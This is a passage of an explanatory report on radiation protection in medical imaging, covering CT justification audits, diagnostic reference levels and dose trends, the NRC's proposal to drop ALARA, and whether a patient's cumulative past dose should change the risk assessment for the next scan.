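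Ignorance of the guidelines is therefore only part of the problem. Moores thinks fear of lawsuits is one cause of the worldwide growth in imaging, and Singer and colleagues suspect that it explains some of the differences between specialties. Neither measured how many scans doctors order for this reason. These scans would be hard to identify from referrals, because a doctor can attach a plausible complaint to almost any request, and the software scores whatever the doctor enters.

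There is more evidence about money, though it is indirect. In four of the seven countries, CT scans at private centres were significantly less likely to be fully appropriate.

| Country | Public centres | Private centres |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 79% | 70% |
| Estonia | 70% | 39% |
| Greece | 72% | 50% |
| Slovenia | 83% | 68% |

Singer and colleagues suggest that private centres may approve doubtful scans to avoid losing patients. But the Estonian figure is based on only 36 private scans, and the comparison does not adjust for the kinds of patients each sector treats. In Greece, 82% of scans on inpatients and emergency patients were fully appropriate, compared with 40% for outpatients. If private centres see more outpatients, that difference, rather than profit, may explain part of the gap.

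### The American mandate

The United States tried to make doctors consult approved software that scores scans against appropriate-use criteria. A 2014 law set this requirement for CT, MRI and nuclear medicine scans ordered for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Doctors could still order a scan that the criteria did not support, but Medicare would eventually require doctors with unusual ordering patterns to get permission in advance.

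The penalties never took effect. *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a web page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists a voluntary period from July 2018 and a testing period from January 2020, during which Medicare did not refuse payment over missing consultation records. After several postponements, CMS paused the programme and rescinded its regulations from 1 January 2024. As of March 2026, it had not given a restart date.

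Doctors' groups had long opposed the mandate. The Texas Medical Association calls its requirements burdensome, costly and duplicative in *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program*. According to the American College of Radiology (2024), CMS still urges hospitals that already have the software to keep using it.

The German trial gives some reason to doubt that compulsory consultation alone would have achieved much. Requiring doctors with unusual ordering patterns to get permission in advance might have been more effective, because someone else could have refused the scan, but Medicare never tried it.

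### Earlier scans as information

A duplicate scan is the clearest example of exposure without benefit. Doctors can easily check for earlier images within their own hospital, but this is much harder between hospitals that cannot open each other's files. A doctor who knows only that the patient remembers "some kind of scan" last week may repeat it because finding the images would take longer. The IAEA wants hospitals to share images and reports over electronic networks.

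The European audit cannot show how common such repeats are, because the auditors did not systematically record earlier imaging. They collected the complaint, the requested scan and basic details of the patient and referrer, so an unnecessary repeat of a well-chosen scan could count as fully appropriate.

Earlier scans matter even to people who see no point in adding up doses. AAPM, for example, roughly holds that past radiation is no reason to refuse a useful scan, but that past images may make a new scan useless.

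Old images can also strengthen the case for a new scan. A radiologist who sees a small spot on a lung can compare it with a scan from two years earlier to see whether it has grown, which neither scan could show alone. For these purposes the doctor needs the images and the report, because a record that the patient received 11 mSv last month does not show which organs were scanned or what the radiologist found.

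## Optimisation: keeping doses down without a ceiling

Once a radiologist has approved a CT scan, staff still have to choose how much radiation to use. Using less makes the image grainier, but radiologists can often make the diagnosis despite some grain. Hospitals accept different amounts of grain and own different scanners, so the same examination can deliver much more radiation at one hospital than at another. Because patients have no dose limit, regulators rely mainly on comparing hospitals to find settings that are needlessly high.

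### How a diagnostic reference level works

A diagnostic reference level is a benchmark dose for one type of examination, such as a routine CT of the abdomen. For CT, it is usually given as a volume CT dose index, which describes the scanner's output in milligray, based on measurements in a standard plastic cylinder. Scanners record this index for every scan, so hospitals can collect it without estimating organ doses.

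A survey typically has four steps:

1. Many hospitals record the dose index for a sample of ordinary adults having the same examination.
2. Each hospital finds its median, the value in the middle of its own sample.
3. The organisers rank the medians and set the reference level at the 75th percentile, so that about three-quarters of the hospitals are at or below it.
4. Any hospital with a median above the level investigates why, and reduces the dose if it can do so without spoiling the images.

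The invented figures below are for abdominal CT at five hospitals.

| Hospital | Median in first survey | Median in second survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 mGy | 8 mGy |
| B | 10 mGy | 10 mGy |
| C | 11 mGy | 11 mGy |
| D | 13 mGy | 13 mGy |
| E | 19 mGy | 12 mGy |
| Reference level | 13 mGy | 12 mGy |

With five hospitals, the 75th percentile is the fourth-lowest median, so the first survey sets the level at 13 mGy and only hospital E has to investigate. The hospital's physicist finds that nobody has switched on dose modulation, which reduces the X-ray output where the body is thinner. Mahadevappa Mahesh, a medical physicist quoted by Hall (2026) in *The Reading Room Podcast*, says that switching it on cuts the dose by 20 to 30% on average. A cut of 25% would bring hospital E to about 14 mGy, still above the level, so the physicist lowers the output further and installs software that cleans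 up grainy images.

When hospital E reaches 12 mGy, the reference level also falls to 12. Hospital D is now above it, although nothing has changed there. Repeated surveys can therefore keep lowering doses, but the reference level only compares hospitals with each other. If all five used twice the radiation they needed, the level would be twice as high as it should be, and four of them would have no reason to investigate. American surveys also report an "achievable dose", the 50th percentile, as a target for hospitals that already meet the reference level.

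### Why the level does not apply to individual patients

Larger patients absorb more of the X-ray beam, so they need a higher output for an equally clear image. If a very large patient at hospital A needs 20 mGy, the staff are not at fault for exceeding the reference level. A single reading is therefore little evidence of whether a hospital's settings are sensible, but a median taken over many patients evens out differences in size. Surveys can also adjust for size. Kalpana Kanal, a medical physicist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues did so when they set American reference levels from 2014 data, according to AuntMinnie's *Researchers establish dose levels for common CT exams*.

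If a hospital's median dose exceeds the reference level, the hospital reviews its equipment and methods while patients continue to have their scans. If staff had to stop at the reference level, a large patient would get an unreadable scan or none at all. A cap on total dose would harm patients in the same way. But comparing medians does little to protect individuals from mistakes. A technician who accidentally gives one patient three times the intended dose will barely change the median, so hospitals need other checks to catch such errors.

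A dose can also be too low. ICRP's wording has moved from "lowest possible" to "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Mendonça, Estrela and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of radiological protection and application of ALARA, ALADA, and ALADAIP*, trace this history and describe a variant proposed in 2014, "as low as diagnostically acceptable", which puts image quality first. They argue that a scan without enough radiation for a good image is no longer justified, just as ICRP considers an ineffective dose of radiotherapy unjustified. If a hospital tried 5 mGy, found the image useless and repeated the scan at 8 mGy, the patient would receive 13 mGy instead of 8. It would be much worse if the poor image led the hospital to miss a tumour.

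The international Basic Safety Standards therefore call for a review when a hospital's typical dose exceeds the reference level, or when it is well below that level and the images are not useful. Dose surveys are much better at finding the first problem, because the dose index does not indicate whether a radiologist could read the scan.

### Evidence that doses have fallen

Kanal's team has since repeated its American survey on a larger scale. UW Medicine's *CT scan radiation doses fell substantially in past decade* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 5.2 million adult CT examinations performed in 2025 at 592 facilities. The researchers took readings from a commercial dose-monitoring platform, calculated reference levels for the ten most common types of examination and compared them with the 2014 levels. Hall's *New Study Shows Substantial Decline in CT Radiation Dosing for Adults*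 (2026) gives the changes for several types.

| Examination | Fall in reference level, 2014 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chest, with injected dye | 31.2% |
| Chest, without dye | 26.7% |
| Bones of the neck, without dye | 25% |
| Neck, with injected dye | 15% |
| Brain, without dye | 3.5% |
| Average of all ten types | 21.8% |

The achievable dose fell by only 9.3%. The reference level is near the upper end of the range of doses and the achievable dose is in the middle, so high doses fell more than typical ones. Comparing hospitals should have this effect, because only those above the reference level have to investigate. But the same pattern would appear if the hospitals with the oldest scanners had replaced them.

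Better technology is the main rival explanation for the fall in doses. AuntMinnie's *CT radiation doses have fallen sharply over past decade* reports that Kanal's team did not design the study to identify causes. The researchers mention more efficient detectors, better dose modulation and software that makes clear images from less radiation. Imaging Technology News' *Advances in CT Continue to Drive Radiation Dose Reduction* (2026) describes a pair of examinations in which a new type of scanner produced a less grainy image at 9 mGy than an older one did at 26 mGy. A hospital could have bought the new scanner for its speed and cut its doses without looking at a reference level. But the two explanations overlap, because a benchmark may persuade a hospital to replace a scanner or switch on a feature it already owns.

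Some of the fall could also come from differences between the two surveys. The 2014 figures came from the American College of Radiology's dose registry, which supplied 1.3 million examinations from 583 facilities. The facilities in the 2025 survey used a commercial dose-monitoring platform and may have paid more attention to dose than most. However, Mahesh, who worked on the study, says that 67% of the data came from community practices, so the facilities were not mainly teaching hospitals. The researchers had also updated how they processed the readings.

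A fall this large would be hard to explain by sampling alone, so dose per scan very probably did decline. The study is much weaker evidence that reference levels caused the decline, because it had no comparison group of hospitals without them.

Brain scans improved least, and Hall suggests that hospitals have paid them less attention. Brain scans may instead have improved earlier. According to an editorial published with the study, the new reference level for head CT is about 20 mGy below the benchmark the American College of Radiology recommended in 2004. A fall of 3.5% since 2014 would account for only a small part of that difference.

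### The American measure of excessive dose

CMS introduced a quality measure for CT dose into Medicare's pay-for-performance programmes in 2025. It is the percentage of a hospital's or doctor's adult CT scans that either use too much radiation or produce an image that is too grainy. The thresholds depend on the reason for the scan, and the calculation adjusts for the patient's size. Unlike a reference level, the measure counts individual scans, and a hospital cannot improve its score by cutting doses until the images are poor.

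CMS had planned to make hospitals report the measure for outpatient scans from 2027, but kept reporting voluntary in its outpatient payment rule for 2026. Hospitals with the worst results can therefore avoid publicity by not reporting. Doses also differ between scanner models, even for patients of similar size in the same hospital, so a poor score may partly reflect old equipment rather than careless settings.

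### The number of scans

A patient's total dose depends on the number of scans and the dose from each, and optimisation reduces only the dose per scan. If that dose falls by 20% while the number of scans rises by 25%, the total is unchanged. CT use in American emergency departments has risen by more than that, nearly doubling since 2013, according to Applied Radiology's *CT Imaging Use in U.S. Emergency Departments Nearly Doubles* (2025).

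Existing reference levels cannot detect this growth because they cover a single examination. Hospital A could scan every patient twice and still report a median of 8 mGy, the lowest of the five. Unless the survey adjusted for size, it could also lower its median by scanning more slim people who did not need a scan. Some specialists have proposed reference levels for recurrent imaging. At present, only justification restrains the number of scans, and the European audit found that it does so imperfectly.

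### A proposal for limits without optimisation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed keeping dose limits for workers and the public but dropping the general duty to keep their doses as low as reasonably achievable. This is the reverse of the system for patients. The NRC regulates commercial reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, but its rules do not cover hospital CT scanners.

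In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC decided to keep the model. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency considered relying entirely on "go/no-go" limits but rejected the idea because the science does not support the claim that radiation is categorically safe below a certain dose.

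The NRC objects mostly to how people apply ALARA. It considers the word "reasonably" too subjective, and believes this leads to overcautious assessments and allows selective or inconsistent enforcement. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports the NRC's complaint that people read ALARA as "as low as possible" and spend money on reductions that do little for safety. In its 1 July announcement, the NRC (2026) also argued that the dose limits are already well below the levels associated with known health effects.

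Too much caution can also harm workers. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker who wears full protective equipment and a respirator to enter an area with airborne radioactive material. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could be more dangerous than a low dose of radiation.

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach" in which the required precautions increase with the expected dose. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor the doses of those who might receive more than 5 mSv, as existing rules require. Below the annual limit of 50 mSv, employers could reject a further precaution by showing that it cost too much. The NRC's example of a reasonable price is $5,200 per person-rem, a unit of total dose equal to 10 mSv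 shared among any number of people. Shielding that spared ten workers 1 mSv each would therefore be worth up to $5,200. At ICRP's nominal risk of 5% per sievert, that price is about $10 million per fatal cancer prevented.

A price of this kind is a form of optimisation, because it sets the benefit of a lower dose against the cost of achieving it. But under the proposal, employers would no longer have a general duty to look for ways to reduce doses.

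The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the NRC has accepted the science but dropped the practice that follows from it. If risk rises in proportion to dose, a worker who receives 40 mSv a year has eight times the added risk of one who receives 5 mSv, though both are under the limit. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the group warns that companies may spend less on shielding and other protection. Its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, says in McDermott's *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (2026) that ALARA already allows trade-offs against cost and that the NRC should improve it rather than drop it.

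The NRC and the nuclear industry do not expect doses to rise towards the limits. Work in areas with more radiation requires restricted access and extra surveys, so employers have a financial reason to keep doses low. That reason may be weaker where good shielding is expensive.

The American limit makes the issue more serious. ICRP's limit allows workers 100 mSv over five years, while the American limit of 50 mSv a year allows 250 mSv. McDermott reports that the NRC once decided against matching ICRP's figure, partly because workers were already receiving less than that. But ALARA was in force at the time, and Higley thinks the United States may need to align its limit with international practice if the principle is dropped. This is probably the best objection to the proposal, because a loose limit matters much more without another rule keeping doses far below it.

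The NRC would also relax some limits. Workers could in some cases exceed an annual limit if their employers took certain steps and their doses stayed within a multi-year total. The NRC would allow exceptions to the public limit case by case and raise a standard for radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. Carers of patients treated with radioactive materials could volunteer for higher doses.

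The expected savings are small. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for industry and $1 million for regulators, although it could not quantify every benefit. If each person-rem is valued at $5,200, an extra 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel out the savings, which is equivalent to 10,000 workers each receiving 2 mSv more a year.

The NRC has not finalised the rule. It published the proposal on 15 July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 August. The executive order required final rules within 18 months of its signing, a deadline that passed in November, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. Even then, existing licence holders could keep their present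 radiation protection programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

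## Whether earlier scans change the risk of the next one

A doctor who justifies each scan separately gives no weight to the radiation the patient has already received, even though twenty scans carry more risk than one. The argument for this is that nobody can undo the earlier risk, and that the next scan adds the same risk whether it is the patient's first or twenty-first. The second claim depends on how cancer risk rises with dose.

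### Why past dose drops out

Let *D* be the dose a patient has already received and *d* the dose from the next scan. Under the linear no-threshold model, risk equals *a* × dose, so:

risk added by the next scan = *a* × (*D* + *d*) − *a* × *D* = *a* × *d*

The past dose cancels out. What remains is the scan's marginal risk, the risk it adds given everything that came before.

*Falling Prey to the Sunk Cost Bias* (Eisenberg et al., 2012) describes two hypothetical patients who may have appendicitis, one who has never had a scan and one who has had twenty, with a total dose of 180 mSv. The table below assumes that the next scan delivers 9 mSv, the average of those twenty, and uses ICRP's nominal risk of 5% per sievert.

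| | No earlier scans | Twenty earlier scans |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from past scans | 0 | 0.9% (1 in 110) |
| Risk added by the next scan | 0.045% (1 in 2,200) | 0.045% (1 in 2,200) |
| Total afterwards | 0.045% | 0.945% |

The second patient ends up with 21 times the total radiation risk of the first, but by refusing the scan, either of them would avoid a risk of only 0.045%. If they are otherwise alike, the scan is equally likely to catch an inflamed appendix before it bursts, so a doctor who would scan one should scan the other.

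The same reasoning applies to scanner settings, as David Larson, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in *Expert panel on monitoring radiation doses from recurrent medical diagnostic procedures* (Frush, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). Turning down the dose for the patient with twenty scans would give her a grainier image, and the reduction in risk would be no more valuable to her than to anyone else.

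Daniel Durand, then at Johns Hopkins University, had made a similar argument in 2011. According to Health Imaging's *AJR: Cumulative dose estimates should not guide CT decision-making*, he also observed that the relative risk falls with each scan. This is true but hardly matters. If both patients have a 20% chance of dying of cancer from other causes, the next scan raises the first patient's total risk by 0.225% of its value and the second's by 0.215%. The potential harm to each patient depends on the absolute increase, which is the same for both.

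Durand went further and suggested that patients with high past doses might gain more from a scan, because they are more likely to have a cancer it could detect. This is a weak reason to scan anyone, because twenty scans raise the lifetime risk of cancer by less than one percentage point, and a scan for appendicitis is a poor way to look for a tumour that may not appear for decades.

### Sunk costs and coin tosses

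A doctor who refuses a useful scan because of a patient's past dose is making a mistake about sunk costs, since refusing the scan does not reduce the risk from earlier scans. A sunk cost is one that no available choice can recover. The best-known mistake about sunk costs is to continue something because of them, as when a company finishes a failing project because it has already spent millions. The same reasoning leads the doctor to refuse a scan that would help the patient.

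The comparison with money can mislead, however. Someone who has already spent £900 on car repairs this month may sensibly put off another £45 repair, because less money is left for food and rent. Under the linear model, a patient has no limited supply of safe dose to use up, so the twenty-first scan does not make a later one riskier.

In a 2014 editorial, Colin Walsh and Dara Murphy, who work at hospitals in Dublin, compare doctors who count past dose to gamblers who expect tails after a run of heads (summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *BJR: Cumulative dose shouldn't influence decisions on CT*). A doctor who believes that the fifth scan is riskier than the first is wrong about the odds in the same way, whereas one who knows that the risks are equal but still refuses the fifth scan is making the sunk-cost mistake.

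Walsh also argued at a radiology conference, according to Radiology Business' *RSNA 2016*, that an earlier scan has either caused a cancer, in which case refusing the next scan will not undo it, or has not, in which case it does not affect the next scan's risk. But this assumes that a scan either causes cancer or has no lasting effect. If it could leave a cell partway to becoming cancerous, a later scan might be more dangerous for that patient. Biological evidence would have to settle whether this happens, since the coin analogy cannot.

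### What radiologists believed

Few radiologists seem to reason as Eisenberg and Durand recommend. Pandharipande and colleagues (2013), in *How Radiation Exposure Histories Influence Physician Imaging Decisions*, asked 578 radiologists at three American academic hospitals to recommend imaging for a hypothetical patient who had already had several CT scans, and 322 replied.

| Response | Number | Share |
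|---|---|---|
| Counted the cancer risk from past scans | 295 of 322 | 92% |
| Accepted the linear no-threshold model | 196 of 322 | 61% |
| Rejected the model | 79 of 322 | 25% |
| Could not judge the model | 47 of 322 | 15% |
| Made a decision consistent with their view of the model | 98 of the 275 who had a view | 36% |
| Understood what the model implied for this patient | 13 of 322 | 4% |

The overall consistency rate of 36% overstates how consistent the radiologists who accepted the model were. Only 27 respondents ignored the past risk, so at most 27 of the 196 who accepted the model can have decided as it implies, and at least 71 of the 98 consistent answers must have come from people who rejected it. Consistency did not differ significantly between the hospitals, or between trainees and senior doctors, so experience does not appear to correct the mistake.

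The survey is good evidence that these radiologists counted past risk without seeing that doing so conflicted with a model most of them accepted. It is much weaker evidence about patient care, because respondents considered only one imaginary patient, 44% of those invited did not reply, and referring doctors, who order most scans, did not take part. The inconsistency also doesn't show which belief was wrong, since a radiologist could resolve it either by ignoring past dose or by giving up the linear model.

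### If risk curves upwards

Suppose that risk rises faster than dose:

risk = *aD* + *bD*²

This is the linear-quadratic model. *Curbing Potential Radiation-Induced Cancer Risks in Oncologic Imaging* (2014), a review for cancer doctors, notes that an influential American committee used such a curve for leukaemia and a straight line for solid tumours. Subtracting the risk before the scan from the risk after it gives:

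risk added by the next scan = *ad* + *bd*² + 2*bDd*

The last term contains *D*, so the risk of the next scan now depends on past dose. To show how much, we can keep *a* at 5% per sievert and choose an illustrative *b* of 5% per sievert squared, which makes the two parts of the curve equal at a dose of one sievert.

| Earlier 9 mSv scans | Past dose | Risk added by the next scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.045% |
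| 20 | 180 mSv | 0.062% |
| 99 | 891 mSv | 0.126% |

The twenty-first scan is about 36% riskier than the first, and the hundredth is nearly three times as risky. Durand says in Radiology Business' *Applications of Cumulative Dose Estimates* that knowing a patient's cumulative dose would be very helpful if research showed that the hundredth scan was riskier than the first.

The calculation treats 180 mSv spread over twenty scans as though it had all arrived at once, which is probably wrong because of how the squared term arises. A single track of radiation can cause DNA damage that the cell repairs badly, and this damage rises in proportion to dose. Two separate tracks can also break DNA in nearby places, and the cell may then join the wrong ends together. This produces the squared term, because doubling the dose doubles the number of breaks and quadruples the number of possible pairs.

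Two breaks can pair only if the first is still open when the second occurs. Cells repair most breaks within hours, so almost none from a scan in March remain open by a scan in June. Each well-spaced scan therefore adds its own *ad* + *bd*², and the term 2*bDd* largely disappears. With the figures above, twenty separate scans carry a total risk of about 0.91%, compared with 1.06% for a single dose of 180 mSv, and the twenty-first scan adds about 0.045%, the same as the first.

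The argument therefore depends on each scan adding its own risk regardless of the others, which is possible even if the risk from a single scan curves upwards with its dose. This independence is more doubtful for several scans on the same day, because the body may not have finished repairing the damage from one scan before the next. Vano and colleagues caution that ten CT scans during a few days in hospital do not carry the same risk as ten over a decade.

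### Damage that lasts

Even with repair, an earlier scan might affect the risk from a later one. *Curbing Potential Radiation-Induced Cancer Risks in Oncologic Imaging* describes a model, proposed by Shuryak and colleagues, in which radiation both creates precancerous cells and promotes the development of existing ones. Under this model, an earlier scan could leave behind precancerous cells that a later scan acts on, even years afterwards.

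AAPM states that no known biological mechanism makes later scans more likely to cause cancer because of earlier exposure. This seems a little too strong if it means that nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism, since Shuryak's model is a candidate. But nobody knows how large the effect would be at imaging doses, and the review advises doctors not to consider past exposure when deciding whether to order a scan.

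That advice is reasonable for urgent scans, because past exposure would have to increase the next scan's risk greatly to change the decision. In the earlier example of a suspected lung clot, the scan averted about 12 times as many deaths as it caused, even on the pessimistic estimate. Past exposure would have to make the scan about 12 times as dangerous before refusing it became the better choice. A much smaller increase could matter for a scan whose benefit only just exceeds its risk. Durand likewise expects better knowledge of cumulative risk to be more useful for screening, such as colon CT in people without symptoms, than in an emergency department.

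### If there is a threshold

Some scientists think that low doses cause no cancer. If risk were zero up to 100 mSv and then rose at the usual 5% per sievert, earlier scans would change the risk of the next one only if separate scans counted towards the same threshold.

If earlier doses count toward a threshold of 100 mSv, a 9 mSv scan adds no risk for a patient who has had no scans before. For a patient who has already received 95 mSv, only the last 4 mSv is above the threshold, and the added risk is 0.02%. A patient with 180 mSv is already past the threshold, so the next scan adds the full 0.045%. Dose history matters here mainly because it identifies patients who can have a scan without risk. As long as risk above the threshold rises no more steeply than in the linear model, no patient faces a higher risk than that model predicts, so a scan that was worthwhile under the linear model is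 still worthwhile.

If the threshold applies to each scan separately, past dose again has no effect on the risk of the next scan. A 9 mSv scan adds no risk, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. This version fits better with the usual reason for believing in a threshold, which is that cells repair the damage from low doses. If they finish the repair before the next scan, no damage is left to accumulate.

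Rejecting the linear model does not by itself give a radiologist a reason to count past dose. Durand also argues that the linear model does not support an alert at 50 or 100 mSv, because it implies no sudden change in risk at either dose. Past dose does matter for skin injury, because irradiated skin takes time to recover and a second large dose before then can do more damage.

### Age and remaining life

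The 5% per sievert is an average, and a patient's own risk depends partly on how long she is likely to live. *Curbing Potential Radiation-Induced Cancer Risks in Oncologic Imaging* gives the projected lifetime risk of developing cancer from a 10 mSv examination:

| Age at the scan | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 in 100,000 | 165 in 100,000 |
| 80 | 17 in 100,000 | 21 in 100,000 |

A 20-year-old woman having her first scan therefore faces nearly eight times the risk from that scan that an 80-year-old woman faces from her twenty-first. A doctor who looked only at cumulative dose would wrongly conclude that the older woman's next scan was the riskier one.

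Part of the reason is that radiation-induced cancers take at least two to five years to appear for leukaemia and five to ten for solid tumours. The British government's *Exposure to ionising radiation from medical imaging safety advice* says many people over 65 will not live long enough to develop one. Serious illness lowers the risk for the same reason. The oncology review cites a calculation by Brenner and colleagues for 70-year-olds with colon cancer. Compared with the usual estimate, the risk that a CT scan would cause lung cancer was 8% lower in patients with the earliest stages of disease and 92% lower in those with the most advanced. The review concludes that doctors should ignore the radiation risk if a patient is likely to die within two years.

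Many patients with long scan histories are old or very ill, so their next scan may add less risk than the average patient's. Children with cancer are an important exception, because more than 80% now survive it and have decades in which a second cancer could develop. Brower and Rehani (2021), in *Radiation risk issues in recurrent imaging*, also warn that patients with long life expectancies are receiving high doses. These patients need particular care with future scans because they are young, and they would need the same care if they had never been scanned.

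The issue is harder when an alternative to CT is scarce. Suppose a hospital has one free MRI appointment and two patients who would otherwise have CT. Walsh doubts that the patient with more past CT scans should get priority. If both are 40 and equally ill, MRI would spare each the same risk. If one is 20 and the other 80, the younger patient has more to gain from MRI. Someone might still favour the patient with the longer history out of fairness, because she has already borne more risk. That is a reasonable view about sharing burdens, but it is not a reason to deny her a useful CT scan when MRI is unavailable.

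### What earlier scans can tell a doctor

A doctor may have a good reason, unrelated to dose, to hesitate over a sixth scan. Pandharipande and colleagues give the example, reported by AuntMinnie, of a patient with vague abdominal pain who has had five clear CT scans in a month. They think the doctor should ask whether another scan would help.

Suppose the patient began with a 20% chance of having a serious disease, and that CT detects nine such cases in ten. The first scan had an 18% chance of finding something. If it was clear, the chance that she has the disease falls to about 2.4%:

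chance of disease after a clear scan = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

A second scan would have at most about a 2.2% chance of finding the disease, one-eighth of the first scan's chance. The true figure may be lower, because whatever made the first scan miss the disease may make the second miss it too. The second scan therefore carries the same radiation risk as the first but has a much smaller expected benefit. A new fever or a sudden worsening of the pain could restore much of that benefit, because the earlier scans cannot show what has developed since.

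Doctors who hesitate to order another scan can test whether the earlier dose is the reason by imagining that all the earlier scans had been radiation-free MRI. If they would no longer object, they were treating the earlier dose as a sunk cost to be counted against the next scan. If they would still object, they have another reason, such as five clear scans suggesting that a sixth is unlikely to help.

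Kidney stones, for example, often recur, and each attack may bring the patient back for another CT scan. Brower and Rehani cite research in which only about 10% of CT scans for suspected stones revealed a different problem, and repeat scans rarely changed treatment. American emergency physicians now advise against CT for patients under 50 who have had stones before and arrive with typical, uncomplicated symptoms. The reason to skip the scan is that doctors already have a good idea of what it will show.

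### A series that has not happened yet

Total dose does matter when someone is choosing a whole series of scans. Suppose a cancer patient's follow-up plan includes ten CT scans of 9 mSv each. Before the first scan, all 90 mSv can be avoided, which corresponds to a nominal risk of 0.45%, or about 1 in 220. After six scans, the patient has already received 54 mSv and only the remaining 36 mSv can be avoided, so only the risk from that remaining dose should influence the plan.

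Walsh and Murphy write that "justifying a fifth CT scan should not be confused with justifying five CT scans." A doctor deciding on a fifth scan should consider what the first four showed but not their radiation dose, whereas a committee writing a five-scan plan should count the dose from all five.

The oncology review recommends that specialists make this calculation for groups of patients before treatment begins. It warns individual doctors against adjusting the schedule much as they go along, because the risks on both sides are small and no single doctor sees enough patients to learn which changes help. For children, whose follow-up usually follows a clinical trial protocol, researchers should consider cumulative dose when they design the protocol.

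The best plan also depends on what doctors are looking for. After surgery for colon cancer, they look for small tumours in the liver, which surgeons may still be able to remove, so the review advises against lowering the dose if that would blur the image. Early testicular cancer usually recurs in lymph nodes, which remain easy to see at much lower doses. Patients may have these scans several times a year, and lowering the dose would reduce the risk from each one.

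### Whether likely future scans should count

Future dose appears to drop out of the algebra just as past dose does. If a patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, will probably have fifteen more scans, today's scan still adds a risk of *a* × *d*. Each later scan will add its own risk, which her doctors can weigh at the time. On this view, the prospect of more scans is no reason to refuse one today.

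The claim is correct if today's choice has no effect on the later scans. Repeating a small dose reduction many times does not make it more worthwhile, because the inconvenience is repeated too. Suppose the patient could have MRI instead of CT by travelling an extra hour. Over ten scans, this would avoid 90 mSv instead of 9, but it would take ten hours instead of one. If avoiding a 1 in 2,200 risk is not worth an hour, avoiding ten such risks is not worth ten hours.

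The answer changes if the inconvenience of switching to another test occurs only once. Suppose switching to MRI takes one extra day of tests at the start, after which each MRI is no more trouble than a CT. The extra day may not be worthwhile to avoid one 9 mSv CT but well worth it to avoid ten. A doctor who considered only today's scan would choose CT every time, even for a patient who needed ten scans.

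Today's scan can also lead to others. Suppose it has a 30% chance of revealing a harmless spot that prompts two more scans of 9 mSv each. The expected extra dose is 0.3 × 18, or 5.4 mSv. If doctors will order those scans only when they are worthwhile, the doctor deciding on today's scan can ignore them, because their expected benefits exceed their risks. But if doctors will order them even when they aren't worthwhile, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit, the amount by which their risks exceed their benefits should count against today's scan.

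A scan today is sometimes unnecessary because another is planned. If a patient has a CT booked for tomorrow and her symptoms can safely wait, scanning her this evening may expose her to more radiation without providing any new information.

Durand accepts that planning for frequent scans is sensible for groups such as people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. He observes that these patients are at high risk of repeated scanning from diagnosis. A doctor can therefore choose a better plan at that point, while most of the dose is still avoidable, whereas an alert set at 100 mSv would come too late.

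### Whether many good decisions can add up to a bad one

Even if each scan is worthwhile, it may seem that a long enough series must eventually do more harm than good. Under fairly simple conditions, it cannot. Let *B* be the expected benefit of each scan and *R* its added risk, both in the same unit, such as deaths averted and deaths caused. If *B* is greater than *R* for every scan, then:

total benefit − total risk = (*B*₁ − *R*₁) + (*B*₂ − *R*₂) + … + (*Bₙ* − *Rₙ*) > 0

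Every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive. The total risk may become large, but the total benefit always exceeds it. This is true of expected results, but a patient can still develop cancer from a scan that was worth having.

The benefits of two scans do not add up if both provide the same information, so scans that are each worthwhile alone can produce a net loss together. Suppose that either scan alone would give a benefit of 10 units at a risk of 6, for a net benefit of 4. If both would find the same clot, having both still gives a benefit of only 10, but at a total risk of 12, which is a net loss of 2.

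The remedy is to judge the second scan in light of the first. Once the first has found the clot, the second adds no benefit and a risk of 6, so the doctor should refuse it. If doctors always estimate what the next scan adds, both the benefits and the risks add up correctly. Even if each unit of dose added more risk than the last, so that past dose mattered, a series of scans would still do more good than harm provided doctors used the correct marginal risk at each step.

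A series of scans can do more good than harm overall and still be worse than an alternative. For example, ten CT scans could each be better than no scan but worse than an MRI scan. To choose the best series, doctors have to compare each scan with its alternatives and, when the scans share downsides, compare whole plans.

The estimates also have to be unbiased for the scans that doctors approve, which is harder than being unbiased across all requests. Suppose every requested scan of a certain type would do 1 unit more harm than good, and doctors' estimates are equally likely to be 3 units too high or 3 too low. The errors cancel out on average across all requests, but doctors approve only the scans that appear to have a net benefit of 2 units and refuse those that appear to have a net loss of 4. After twenty approved scans, they believe the total net benefit is 40 units, when there has actually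 been a net loss of 20.

Estimates that are right on average across all requests can therefore be much too favourable for the approved ones. The proof holds only if they are right on average for the scans doctors actually perform. If estimates are very uncertain, doctors should demand a larger apparent benefit before approving a scan.

The proof does not justify a scan when *B* is smaller than *R*, and the European audit rated about 8% of CT scans inappropriate. A small overestimate of *B* that barely matters for one scan can do twenty times as much harm if it is repeated over twenty scans. If a patient has had many scans that never changed her treatment, her doctors may be overestimating *B*, which is a reason to examine the next request more carefully.

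## Where medicine does count a patient's cumulative dose

The case for ignoring a patient's past CT dose depends on each scan adding a cancer risk that earlier scans do not change. But earlier exposures do increase the risk that the next one will cause skin burns in X-ray-guided procedures, spinal cord damage in radiotherapy or heart failure with the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, so doctors keep a running total for each.

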